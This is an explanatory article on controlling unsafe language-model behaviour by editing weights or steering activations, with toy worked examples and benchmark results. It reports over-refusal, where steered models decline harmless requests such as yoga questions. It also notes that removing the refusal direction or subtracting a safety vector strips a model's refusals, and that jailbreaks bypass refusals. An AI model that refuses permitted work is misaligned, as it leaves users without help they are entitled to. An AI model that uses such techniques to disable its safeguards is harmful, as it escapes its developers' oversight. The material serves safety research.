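# Weight edits and activation steering as ways to control unsafe behaviour in language models

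## What weights and activations are, and how control is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Two sets of numbers determine its output. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and they stay fixed while it answers. Llama-3-8B, an open model used in many experiments in this field, has about eight billion weights. The activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each input. A developer who wants to stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions, for example, can either edit the stored weights once or change the activations every time the model runs.

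### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting value of its residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another. The residual stream vector may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

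Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

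$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

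The weights are in the matrices inside these parts. A basic MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The constant offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are called biases. Each number that comes out of $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron, and each column of $W_2$ is the vector that neuron adds to the stream. Doubling a column makes its neuron add twice as much on every input that activates it. All later layers then receive a different stream, so their activations change too, even though their weights are unchanged.

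In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" against "model", to find attention heads (units that run in parallel within an attention layer) whose attention shifts to the harmful word. They also looked for heads and neurons whose output lines up with the model's internal signature of refusal. Then they multiplied the output weights of all these components by constants, without any training. They tested the edited models on harmful requests with an optimised string of characters attached, a standard way to break a model's refusals. Averaged over six open models, the share of requests that drew a safe response rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. The downstream effect was also clear when they switched off the early detection heads instead, which weakened the contribution of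 the later refusal heads.

### Direction, projection, subspace and rank

Suppose a model's residual stream had only two entries, and its average activation was (5, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference between these averages is (4, 3), a vector of length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), which has the same direction but length 1. In a real model, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests is the refusal direction.

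The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. It is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the direction (0.8, 0.6), the harmful average (5, 5) has a projection of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and the harmless average (1, 2) has a projection of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. The projection can therefore be used to measure the difference between them along this direction. It can also be used to remove that difference. Subtracting 7 × (0.8, 0.6) from the harmful average leaves (−0.6, 0.8), and subtracting 2 × (0.8, 0.6) from the harmless average leaves the same vector, so no later layer could distinguish the two.

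A subspace is everything one can reach by scaling and adding a given set of directions. The multiples of (0.8, 0.6) form a line through the origin, a subspace of one dimension. Add any direction off that line and the subspace becomes the whole plane. Rank is the corresponding count for a matrix: the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

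This matrix turns (5, 5) into (4, 3) and (1, 2) into (0.8, 0.6). Every output falls on the same line, so the matrix has rank 1. If a developer added it to one of the model's weight matrices, the edit would push activations only along the refusal direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

How much of this carries over to real models is partly an empirical question. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, with the projection measuring its strength, is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. They also discuss superposition, the hypothesis that models encode many more features than they have dimensions. In that case, the directions cannot all be at right angles. If (1, 0) in the toy model encoded medical vocabulary, moving an activation 5 units along the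 refusal direction would also move it 4 units along the medical one, and the model might start declining questions about aspirin.

### Fine-tuning and its variants

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, note that this is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before.

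In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with the answers the developer wants. Training adjusts the weights so that each token of the target answer becomes more probable after the tokens that precede it. This is how a model that only continues text learns to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to a prompt about the US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, gives the right name and then continues with unrelated facts and web metadata, while Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answers in two sentences and stops.

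Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences as a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training signal applies to whole answers, both good and bad. The score only approximates what people want, and a model can over-optimise it, so developers also limit how much the training changes the model.

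Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) carries out such training with fewer trainable parameters. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, but it limits the update to rank 8 at most. According to *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025), the method relies on the observation that the changes a model needs often have low rank.

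Refusal training uses any of these methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests, and it can take little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the fine-tuning examples was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The other examples matter too, because a model that sees only refusals may learn to refuse requests in general. The training set in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) balances 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals against 4,700 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, including 200 harmless prompts that only look dangerous.

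### Measuring control

Four measures recur in this literature. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that the model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

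Measuring control requires testing a model on harmless requests and ordinary tasks as well as harmful requests. A program that prints "I can't help with that" in response to every input would refuse 100 out of 100 harmful requests, giving it an attack success rate of zero. It would also refuse 100 out of 100 harmless requests and solve no mathematics problems. A decent model that refuses 92 of the harmful requests and 3 of the harmless ones would be far more useful, despite its lower refusal rate on harmful requests.

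A milder version of this happens in practice. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, included a baseline that adds a refusal direction to the model's activations on every request, and tried it on 30 combinations of model and type of harm. It refused between 39.4% and 92.4% of harmful prompts, but also between 22.2% and 68.0% of harmless ones, where the unmodified models refused 1.4% at most. And a model can refuse too much and too little at once. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, OR-Bench, four of their models came out as follows:

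| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so at least on this test, a model can be safe without often refusing harmless prompts.

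Attack success rates need more care than the other figures. A response that fails to refuse may still be useless to an attacker, for instance because it is gibberish. For that reason *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores refusal and harm separately on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The scoring rule can also greatly change the measured rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), asking the same harmful questions several times appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% when another language model graded the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every response and found that they largely agreed on over-refusal but disagreed considerably on harmful compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison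 requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. A gap of a few points between two papers therefore probably means very little, and is weaker evidence than a gap within one paper under one scoring rule.

Measures of utility are even cruder. Kasliwal and colleagues use MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following explicit instructions), which they call coarse indicators. An edit could leave all three scores unchanged and still damage something that none of them tests.

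### What to do with an unsafe model

When a finished model turns out to behave unsafely, its developer has to decide what to do about it, and full retraining takes a lot of computing. Lambert puts the initial training of DeepSeek V3 at 2.8 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), with another 147,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into the reasoning model R1. Even the later stages can take weeks. Extending the reinforcement learning of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Working out the recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few runs. A small, targeted change is therefore appealing, and there are four views about where to make it.

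- Edit the weights, because the result is an ordinary model file that runs at full speed on standard software, with no extra machinery for each request; Kasliwal and colleagues argue along these lines.
- Steer the activations, because the change is local and a developer can adjust it or switch it off at any moment, which is the position of Ostermann and colleagues.
- The choice matters less than it seems, because a weight edit acts by changing activations and a steering vector amounts to a changed bias, so the two are largely one operation, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, maintain and as Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, accept for small changes but not in general.
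- Neither the weights nor the activations contain a separate part for safety, so any edit strong enough to change safe behaviour will disturb other abilities too.

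## The case for editing weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The difference between the weights before and after is a list of numbers, one per weight, which a developer can store, rescale and add to a different model. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this difference a task vector and found that adding or subtracting it changes a model's behaviour in fairly predictable ways. Later methods for repairing unsafe models build on that finding.

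### Task arithmetic

If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after it, the task vector and the edit are

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

where $\theta$ is the model to edit and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Starting from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, a strength of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, 0.5 stops halfway, and a negative number moves the model away from the task. Ilharco and colleagues picked $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data.

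"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, less toxic. Fine-tuning the model on internet comments with high toxicity scores made 57% of its generated text toxic. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model reduced the toxic share of 1,000 generations from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the direction of the edit mattered. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments was less effective, leaving 1.8% of generations toxic. Training the model to become worse at predicting toxic comments removed all the toxicity but made the model unusable, with perplexity above ten billion.

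Adding task vectors combines skills in one model. With image classifiers, combining two tasks this way gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and combining all eight tasks gave 91.2%. The reason this works isn't obvious, because neural networks are nonlinear and two changes to the weights could easily interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles and speculated that this limits the interference. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the activations of a model with two added task vectors are close to the sum of the activations of two models with one vector each. This describes the effect more precisely but doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds for every pair of edits.

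### Adding safety back

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) measured this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on programming and on school mathematics. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the questions in CatQA, the paper's set of 550 harmful questions. After fine-tuning, the average rose to 33.6% with LoRA and 22.2% with full fine-tuning. The paper's remedy, RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"), adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model.

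Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained a safety vector by fine-tuning a copy of a safe model on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers, then subtracting the copy's weights from the original's. They argue that this difference should mainly reflect safety, because the brief training removes safety while leaving most of the model's helpfulness in place. Subtracting the weights from before safety training from those after it would capture helpfulness as well as harmlessness, because developers usually train for both at the same time.

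Suppose a model had just two weights. The safe model is at (1.0, 0.5) and the harmful-tuned copy at (0.4, 0.7), so the safety vector is (0.6, −0.2). A developer has meanwhile fine-tuned the safe model on some task, which moved it to (0.7, 1.5). Adding half the safety vector gives

$$(0.7,\ 1.5) + 0.5 \times (0.6,\ -0.2) = (1.0,\ 1.4)$$

The first weight is back at its value in the safe model, and the second keeps most of its increase. RESTA assumes that fine-tuning makes the change the developer wanted but also moves the weights backwards along the safety vector. Here the total change was (−0.3, 1.0). If the backward step was (−0.3, 0.1), which is half the length of the safety vector, the wanted change was (0, 0.9), and the repair recovers it exactly. With a real model, nobody knows how large the backward step was. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a strength of one half throughout.

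GPT-4 judged the answers. Averaged over the five fine-tuned models and three other sets of harmful questions, the share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for full fine-tuning. For LoRA, the repair also used a technique called DARE, which deleted a random 30% of the changes that fine-tuning had made and scaled up the rest. The repair lowered task performance by about 2.41% with LoRA and 0.47% with full fine-tuning. The vector came from English questions but also helped in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, unsafe answers from the LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far above the original model's 10.2%.

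### Filtering the safety vector

A short course of harmful training changes millions of weights, and there is no reason to expect every change to concern safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to keep only the part that does. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the safe model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, and subtract it from the original to get a safety vector.
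2. Run the safe model on 128 harmful questions paired with its own refusals, and record what each weight matrix outputs.
3. Standardise these outputs and apply singular value decomposition, a procedure that finds the main directions in a set of vectors and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for.
4. Keep the top-ranked directions for each matrix.
5. Project the safety vector onto those directions, discard the rest of it, and add what remains to the fine-tuned model.

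If the two weights in the example form one column of a matrix, and the safe model's outputs during refusals vary only along the first coordinate, the projection turns the safety vector (0.6, −0.2) into (0.6, 0). Adding half of this to the task model gives (1.0, 1.5), so the repair no longer changes the second weight.

Zhou and colleagues base the cut-off in step 4 on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variation, it contributes $-p_i \log p_i$ to the total entropy. They keep just enough directions for their contributions to exceed a chosen fraction $\eta$ of that total. For example, three directions with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the first makes up 31% of the total and the first two together 71%. With $\eta = 0.5$ the method keeps two directions, whereas a cut-off at half the variation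 would keep one. The number kept also varies a lot between matrices. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at $\eta = 0.9$, two attention matrices differed by more than 30% in the proportion of directions they retained.

One test of LSSF used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten categories, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. The fine-tuned model had 63% accuracy and refused 4% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. With LSSF, it had 64% accuracy and refused all of them. RESTA cut accuracy to 25% and raised refusals only to 33%. The gap between the two methods was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where RESTA had 63% accuracy and refused 94% of the requests, compared with 68% and 100% for LSSF.

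RESTA may have performed poorly partly because Zhou and colleagues added the whole safety vector, while Bhardwaj and colleagues had added half. Adding too much of the vector would plausibly damage both task performance and refusals, so the comparison is weaker evidence about RESTA at its usual strength than it appears.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows more about what a safety vector contains. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past refusals). Its refusal rate on one jailbreak set rose from 81% to 92%, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score for following explicit instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. They then added to the original model only the part of that weight change that the filter kept. This model also refused 92% of the jailbreaks, but it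 scored 68.5 on BBH and 81.9 on following instructions. So the full change affected a good deal besides safety, and in this model most of the damage came from the part the filter removed.

### A cleaner vector and a gentler merge

Filtering takes the safety vector as given. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, instead change the harmful training that produces it. They start from an aligned model with the same architecture as the one they want to repair, and train it on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. During this training, they replace the model with a straight-line approximation:

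$$\text{output}(w) \approx \text{output}(w_0) + \nabla f \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ is the list of starting weights, $w$ is the list as training changes it, and $\nabla f$ is the slope of the output with respect to each weight, measured once at the start. The straight-line version makes the effects of separate weight changes add up exactly. Suppose the output is $w^2$ and a single weight starts at $w = 1$. Raising $w$ by 0.1 adds 0.21 to the output and raising it by 0.2 adds 0.44, for a total of 0.65, but raising it by 0.3 adds 0.69. The straight-line version has a slope of 2 everywhere, so the effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Wu and colleagues draw on earlier findings that task vectors trained this way interfere less with one another. But the final model is still the ordinary nonlinear one, so exact addition holds only in training.

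The merge then scales the safety vector twice. It first scales the whole vector by a single factor, so that its length is a fixed fraction of the task vector's length, a tenth by default. It then reduces each layer's part of the safety vector, most strongly where the model's new skill and its safety seem to use the same directions. To measure this overlap, the method decomposes each layer's part of both vectors into their main directions and computes a score, $s$. It then multiplies the layer's part of the safety vector by $e^{-s}$, so a layer with no overlap scores 0 and keeps its full share, while a layer that scores 1 keeps 37%.

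The tests used three public models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B. The figures below are for the version that edits only the MLPs in the middle layers. Unsafe rates are averages over four sets of harmful questions, and utility is the share of questions in its own field that a model answers correctly.

| Field | Unsafe, before repair | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Utility, before repair | Utility, RESTA | Utility, EnchTable |
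|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

RESTA made the medical model less safe than it had been before the repair, so models need testing after a safety vector is added. EnchTable did well in all three fields, but its lead over RESTA varied more on other architectures. For a programming model from the Qwen2.5 family, the two methods left nearly the same rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions (5.4% for EnchTable and 5.6% for RESTA), though EnchTable had higher utility. For a Mistral model, EnchTable cut the rate from 64.8% to a still substantial 15.0%. Some jailbreaks also continued to work on the repaired Llama models, which gave unsafe answers to fewer than 10% of harmful requests in slang or role play, but to between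 25% and 45% when the prompt misrepresented its purpose.

The method depends on both of its parts. In the code model, a vector from straight-line training without any scaling left the unsafe rate at 80.6% and utility at 67.4%, both almost unchanged. Scaling an ordinary safety vector gave 63.7% and 57.7%. Combining the two, in the version that edits attention layers, gave 2.9% and 63.2%. The scaling seems to have made the safety vector stronger here, since shrinking an edit that had almost no effect would be unlikely to make it work, although Wu and colleagues present scaling as a way to keep the vector from being too strong. The strength must also fall within a narrow range. The unsafe rate was lowest when the safety vector was about 12% as long as the task vector, and it rose again beyond that. The conference reviewers accepted the paper but raised the burden of tuning such settings as a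 concern.

### An ordinary checkpoint

Advocates of weight edits care as much about how a developer will run the model as about these results. An edited checkpoint (the saved file of a model's weights) has the same size and layout as the original, so any software that ran the original can run it. Ilharco and colleagues point out that task arithmetic adds nothing to the memory or computing a model needs when it answers.

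Kasliwal and colleagues argue that a company serving a model at scale needs safety controls that are reliable, easy to audit and cheap to run. In their view, steering is easy to prototype but adds code that must intervene in the model's computation on every generation. A weight edit replaces these repeated interventions with a single offline change. The added arithmetic is probably a smaller burden than the added code. Steering with one vector takes a few thousand additions to the residual stream, in a layer that already performs many millions of multiplications. But someone has to maintain the code, and anyone who downloads the weights without it gets the unsteered model.

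*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) also argues that steering for refusal can make a model's text less coherent. Its own method uses a steering vector but writes it into the weights, in a low-rank space related to safety.

Repair methods also differ in what a developer has to supply. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library that covers more than thirty ways to repair a fine-tuned model, sorts them partly by this. Retraining with an added safety objective requires the original fine-tuning data and takes hours. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular material, requires examples of that material. Weight arithmetic requires two reference checkpoints and produces a repaired one in seconds. Steering works with any model whose activations the developer can reach, but it leaves the checkpoint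 unchanged and adds code around it, so Seth and colleagues exclude it from their weight-level comparisons. Two of them also co-wrote the paper by Kasliwal and colleagues, so this isn't independent support. Wu and colleagues stress that a service provider or a regulator could repair a model without access to its training data, which its developer may never have published.

The last advantage is that edits can be combined by addition. A developer could add an edit for requests about crime to one for sexual content and ship a single file. Kasliwal and colleagues combined two and then three such edits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each limited to under 5% of the parameters. Each edit kept its selectivity to within about two percentage points. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and at most three edits. In Ilharco and colleagues' work on image classifiers, models with two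 task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy, while models with eight kept 91.2%, which suggests that interference builds up as developers add more edits.

### Extra training, shared architecture and unwanted content

Making a safety vector requires harmful fine-tuning first. This seems to undercut the claim that these methods avoid retraining, but they can be defended on the grounds that the runs are small and the vector is reusable. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 examples and applied the same vector to every model they had fine-tuned by a given method. Wu and colleagues say their harmful training is done only once for each architecture. They report that their method, EnchTable, took 395 seconds, against 18,112 seconds for full fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. EnchTable also had lower unsafe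 rates in that comparison. These methods save time for anyone with many models to repair. With only one model, making the vector and finding the right strength use up more of the time saved.

Besides computing time, the method requires a developer to produce a model that answers harmful questions. Anyone who obtains the safety vector can subtract it from a safe model to make another such model.

The requirement for a shared architecture is more restrictive. Addition works weight by weight, so two models must have the same number of weights in the same arrangement. Even this may not be enough, because two models trained separately from scratch can have matrices of identical size in which the corresponding neurons do unrelated things. Ilharco and colleagues experimented only with models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. They pointed out that many models meet this condition. In 2022,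 more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face came from the same initial version of BERT-base, a popular language model. EnchTable also needs a related model with intact safety training. When Wu and colleagues derived the vector from a base model without such training, the repaired model still gave unsafe answers 72.7% of the time.

Two recent methods transfer task vectors between models of different widths. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) examines how an update changes one model's intermediate activations, finds the rotation that best aligns that model's activation space with a second model's, and uses the rotation to build an update with the same effect in the second model. The models can also differ in pretraining data. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) requires the models to share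 the same general design. Both methods aim to preserve task skills. Refusal may be harder to transfer, because a small error that lowers a classifier's accuracy by a point could be enough to let a jailbreak through.

The most serious objection, which the vector's critics and users largely accept, is that it encodes more than safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the harmful-tuning recipe to keep helpfulness out of the vector. Zhou and colleagues measured a collapse in reasoning and instruction following, which shows how much else a weight change that improves refusals can contain. LSSF and EnchTable both try to address this, and they clearly do better than adding the raw vector. But as Seth and colleagues observe, a more selective edit depends more on locating safety correctly, and researchers disagree about whether safety occupies its own subspace at all.

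The evidence for selectivity also has a gap, because the tests don't check whether a repaired model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The safety tests for RESTA, LSSF and EnchTable consist of harmful questions, and the other tests cover ordinary skills such as coding, classification and medical exams. A repaired medical model might, for example, start refusing to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a drug and still score just as well on a multiple-choice exam.

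## The case for steering activations

Because steering leaves the model file unchanged, a developer can choose a different strength for each request or leave the steering vector out. Researchers first used the method mainly to change the topic and tone of a model's output, and soon applied it to refusal.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described activation addition, which needs only two prompts. They ran a model on a pair with opposite meanings, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer for each, and subtracted the second record from the first. They scaled the resulting vector and added it to the stream at that layer while the model processed a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but when they added the love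 vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The method worked well for topics. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for weddings applied at the best layer steered more than 90% of completions to that topic, compared with a baseline of about 2%. The effect declined in later layers. Toxicity was harder to change. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but also made its text less fluent. The score for Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

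Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider approach in *Representation Engineering*. They proposed studying a network through the patterns of activation that represent high-level concepts, instead of tracing individual neurons and their connections. To locate a concept, they prompt the model to assess how much of it each of many texts contains, then fit a linear model to the activations. This gives a direction that researchers can use to monitor the model, and pushing activations along it can change the model's behaviour. Their methods for increasing honesty raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

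A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts also picks up any other differences between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's therefore cancels out the wording of the question.

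### Difference in means

Let $D^+$ be a set of examples that show the behaviour, $D^-$ a set that show its opposite, and $h(x)$ the activation for example $x$ at a chosen layer and token. The steering vector is the difference in means, and the update adds a multiple of it:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. If the examples come in pairs, $v$ is also the average of the differences within the pairs.

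Take the toy model with two activations again. Suppose two harmful requests give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with a mean of (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (1, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). Then $v$ = (4, 3). A new harmless request arrives with the activation (2, 1), whose projection onto the refusal direction (0.8, 0.6) is 2.2. Steering at two strengths gives

$$\alpha = 0.5:\ (4,\ 2.5) \qquad\qquad \alpha = 1:\ (6,\ 4)$$

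The projections are now 4.7 and 7.2. The full-strength value, 7.2, is close to the average of 7 for harmful requests, so the later layers receive about the same refusal signal as they would for a harmful request, and the model will probably decline.

The update adds the same amount to every activation, so a harmful request already at 7 would move to 12. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the final behaviour depends on both $\alpha$ and how much of the behaviour was already present. High strengths can also move activations far from anything in the examples. At $\alpha$ = 10, the harmless request would end up at (42, 31). Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at larger values.

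At moderate strengths, Panickssery and colleagues shifted multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours they tested, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.56 at a strength of −1 and 0.86 at +1. Steering was less predictable when combined with other methods. When a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) told the model to refuse, the probability was 0.95, and adding the refusal vector lowered it to 0.92.

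### One direction that causes refusal

The best-known result about refusal came from interpretability research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and for every token that the chat format places after the instruction, which gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick one vector for each model.

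To test the vector, the researchers added it at the layer it came from, on every token, while the models responded to 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request for three health benefits of yoga. The unmodified models typically answer such requests, but with the vector added, they refused. Gemma 7B wrote that information about yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers suppressed the vector's direction instead, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

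These interventions provide stronger evidence than a classifier would. A classifier that can tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations shows that the activations contain this information, but the model might not use it. Changing the activations along a direction and seeing the behaviour change shows that the direction has a causal effect. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend steering as a causal test, but they warn that it doesn't explain the whole mechanism. A vector can affect several features at once or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, and refusal may involve more than one direction.

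The choice of examples also affects what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, so their vector could include a signal for harm as well as one for refusal. *AlphaSteer* (2025) sorts prompts by whether the model refuses or complies. The two methods would differ in how they sort harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it declines.

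### Steering only when a condition holds

Kasliwal and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector to every request tends to make a model refuse harmless ones, such as requests to discuss yoga. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Their method, CAST, checks each prompt and adds the vector only if the prompt meets a set condition.

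CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ causes refusal, as before. The condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests or questions about law. The update is

$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

where $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The function $f$ equals 1 if the similarity passes a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

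Suppose that $c$ is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.6. The part of the activation (5, 5) along $c$ is (5, 0), which has length 5. Dividing this by the length of (5, 5) gives a similarity of 0.71. This passes the check, so the system adds the refusal vector and keeps adding it for the rest of the answer. The activation (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.45, so the system leaves it unchanged.

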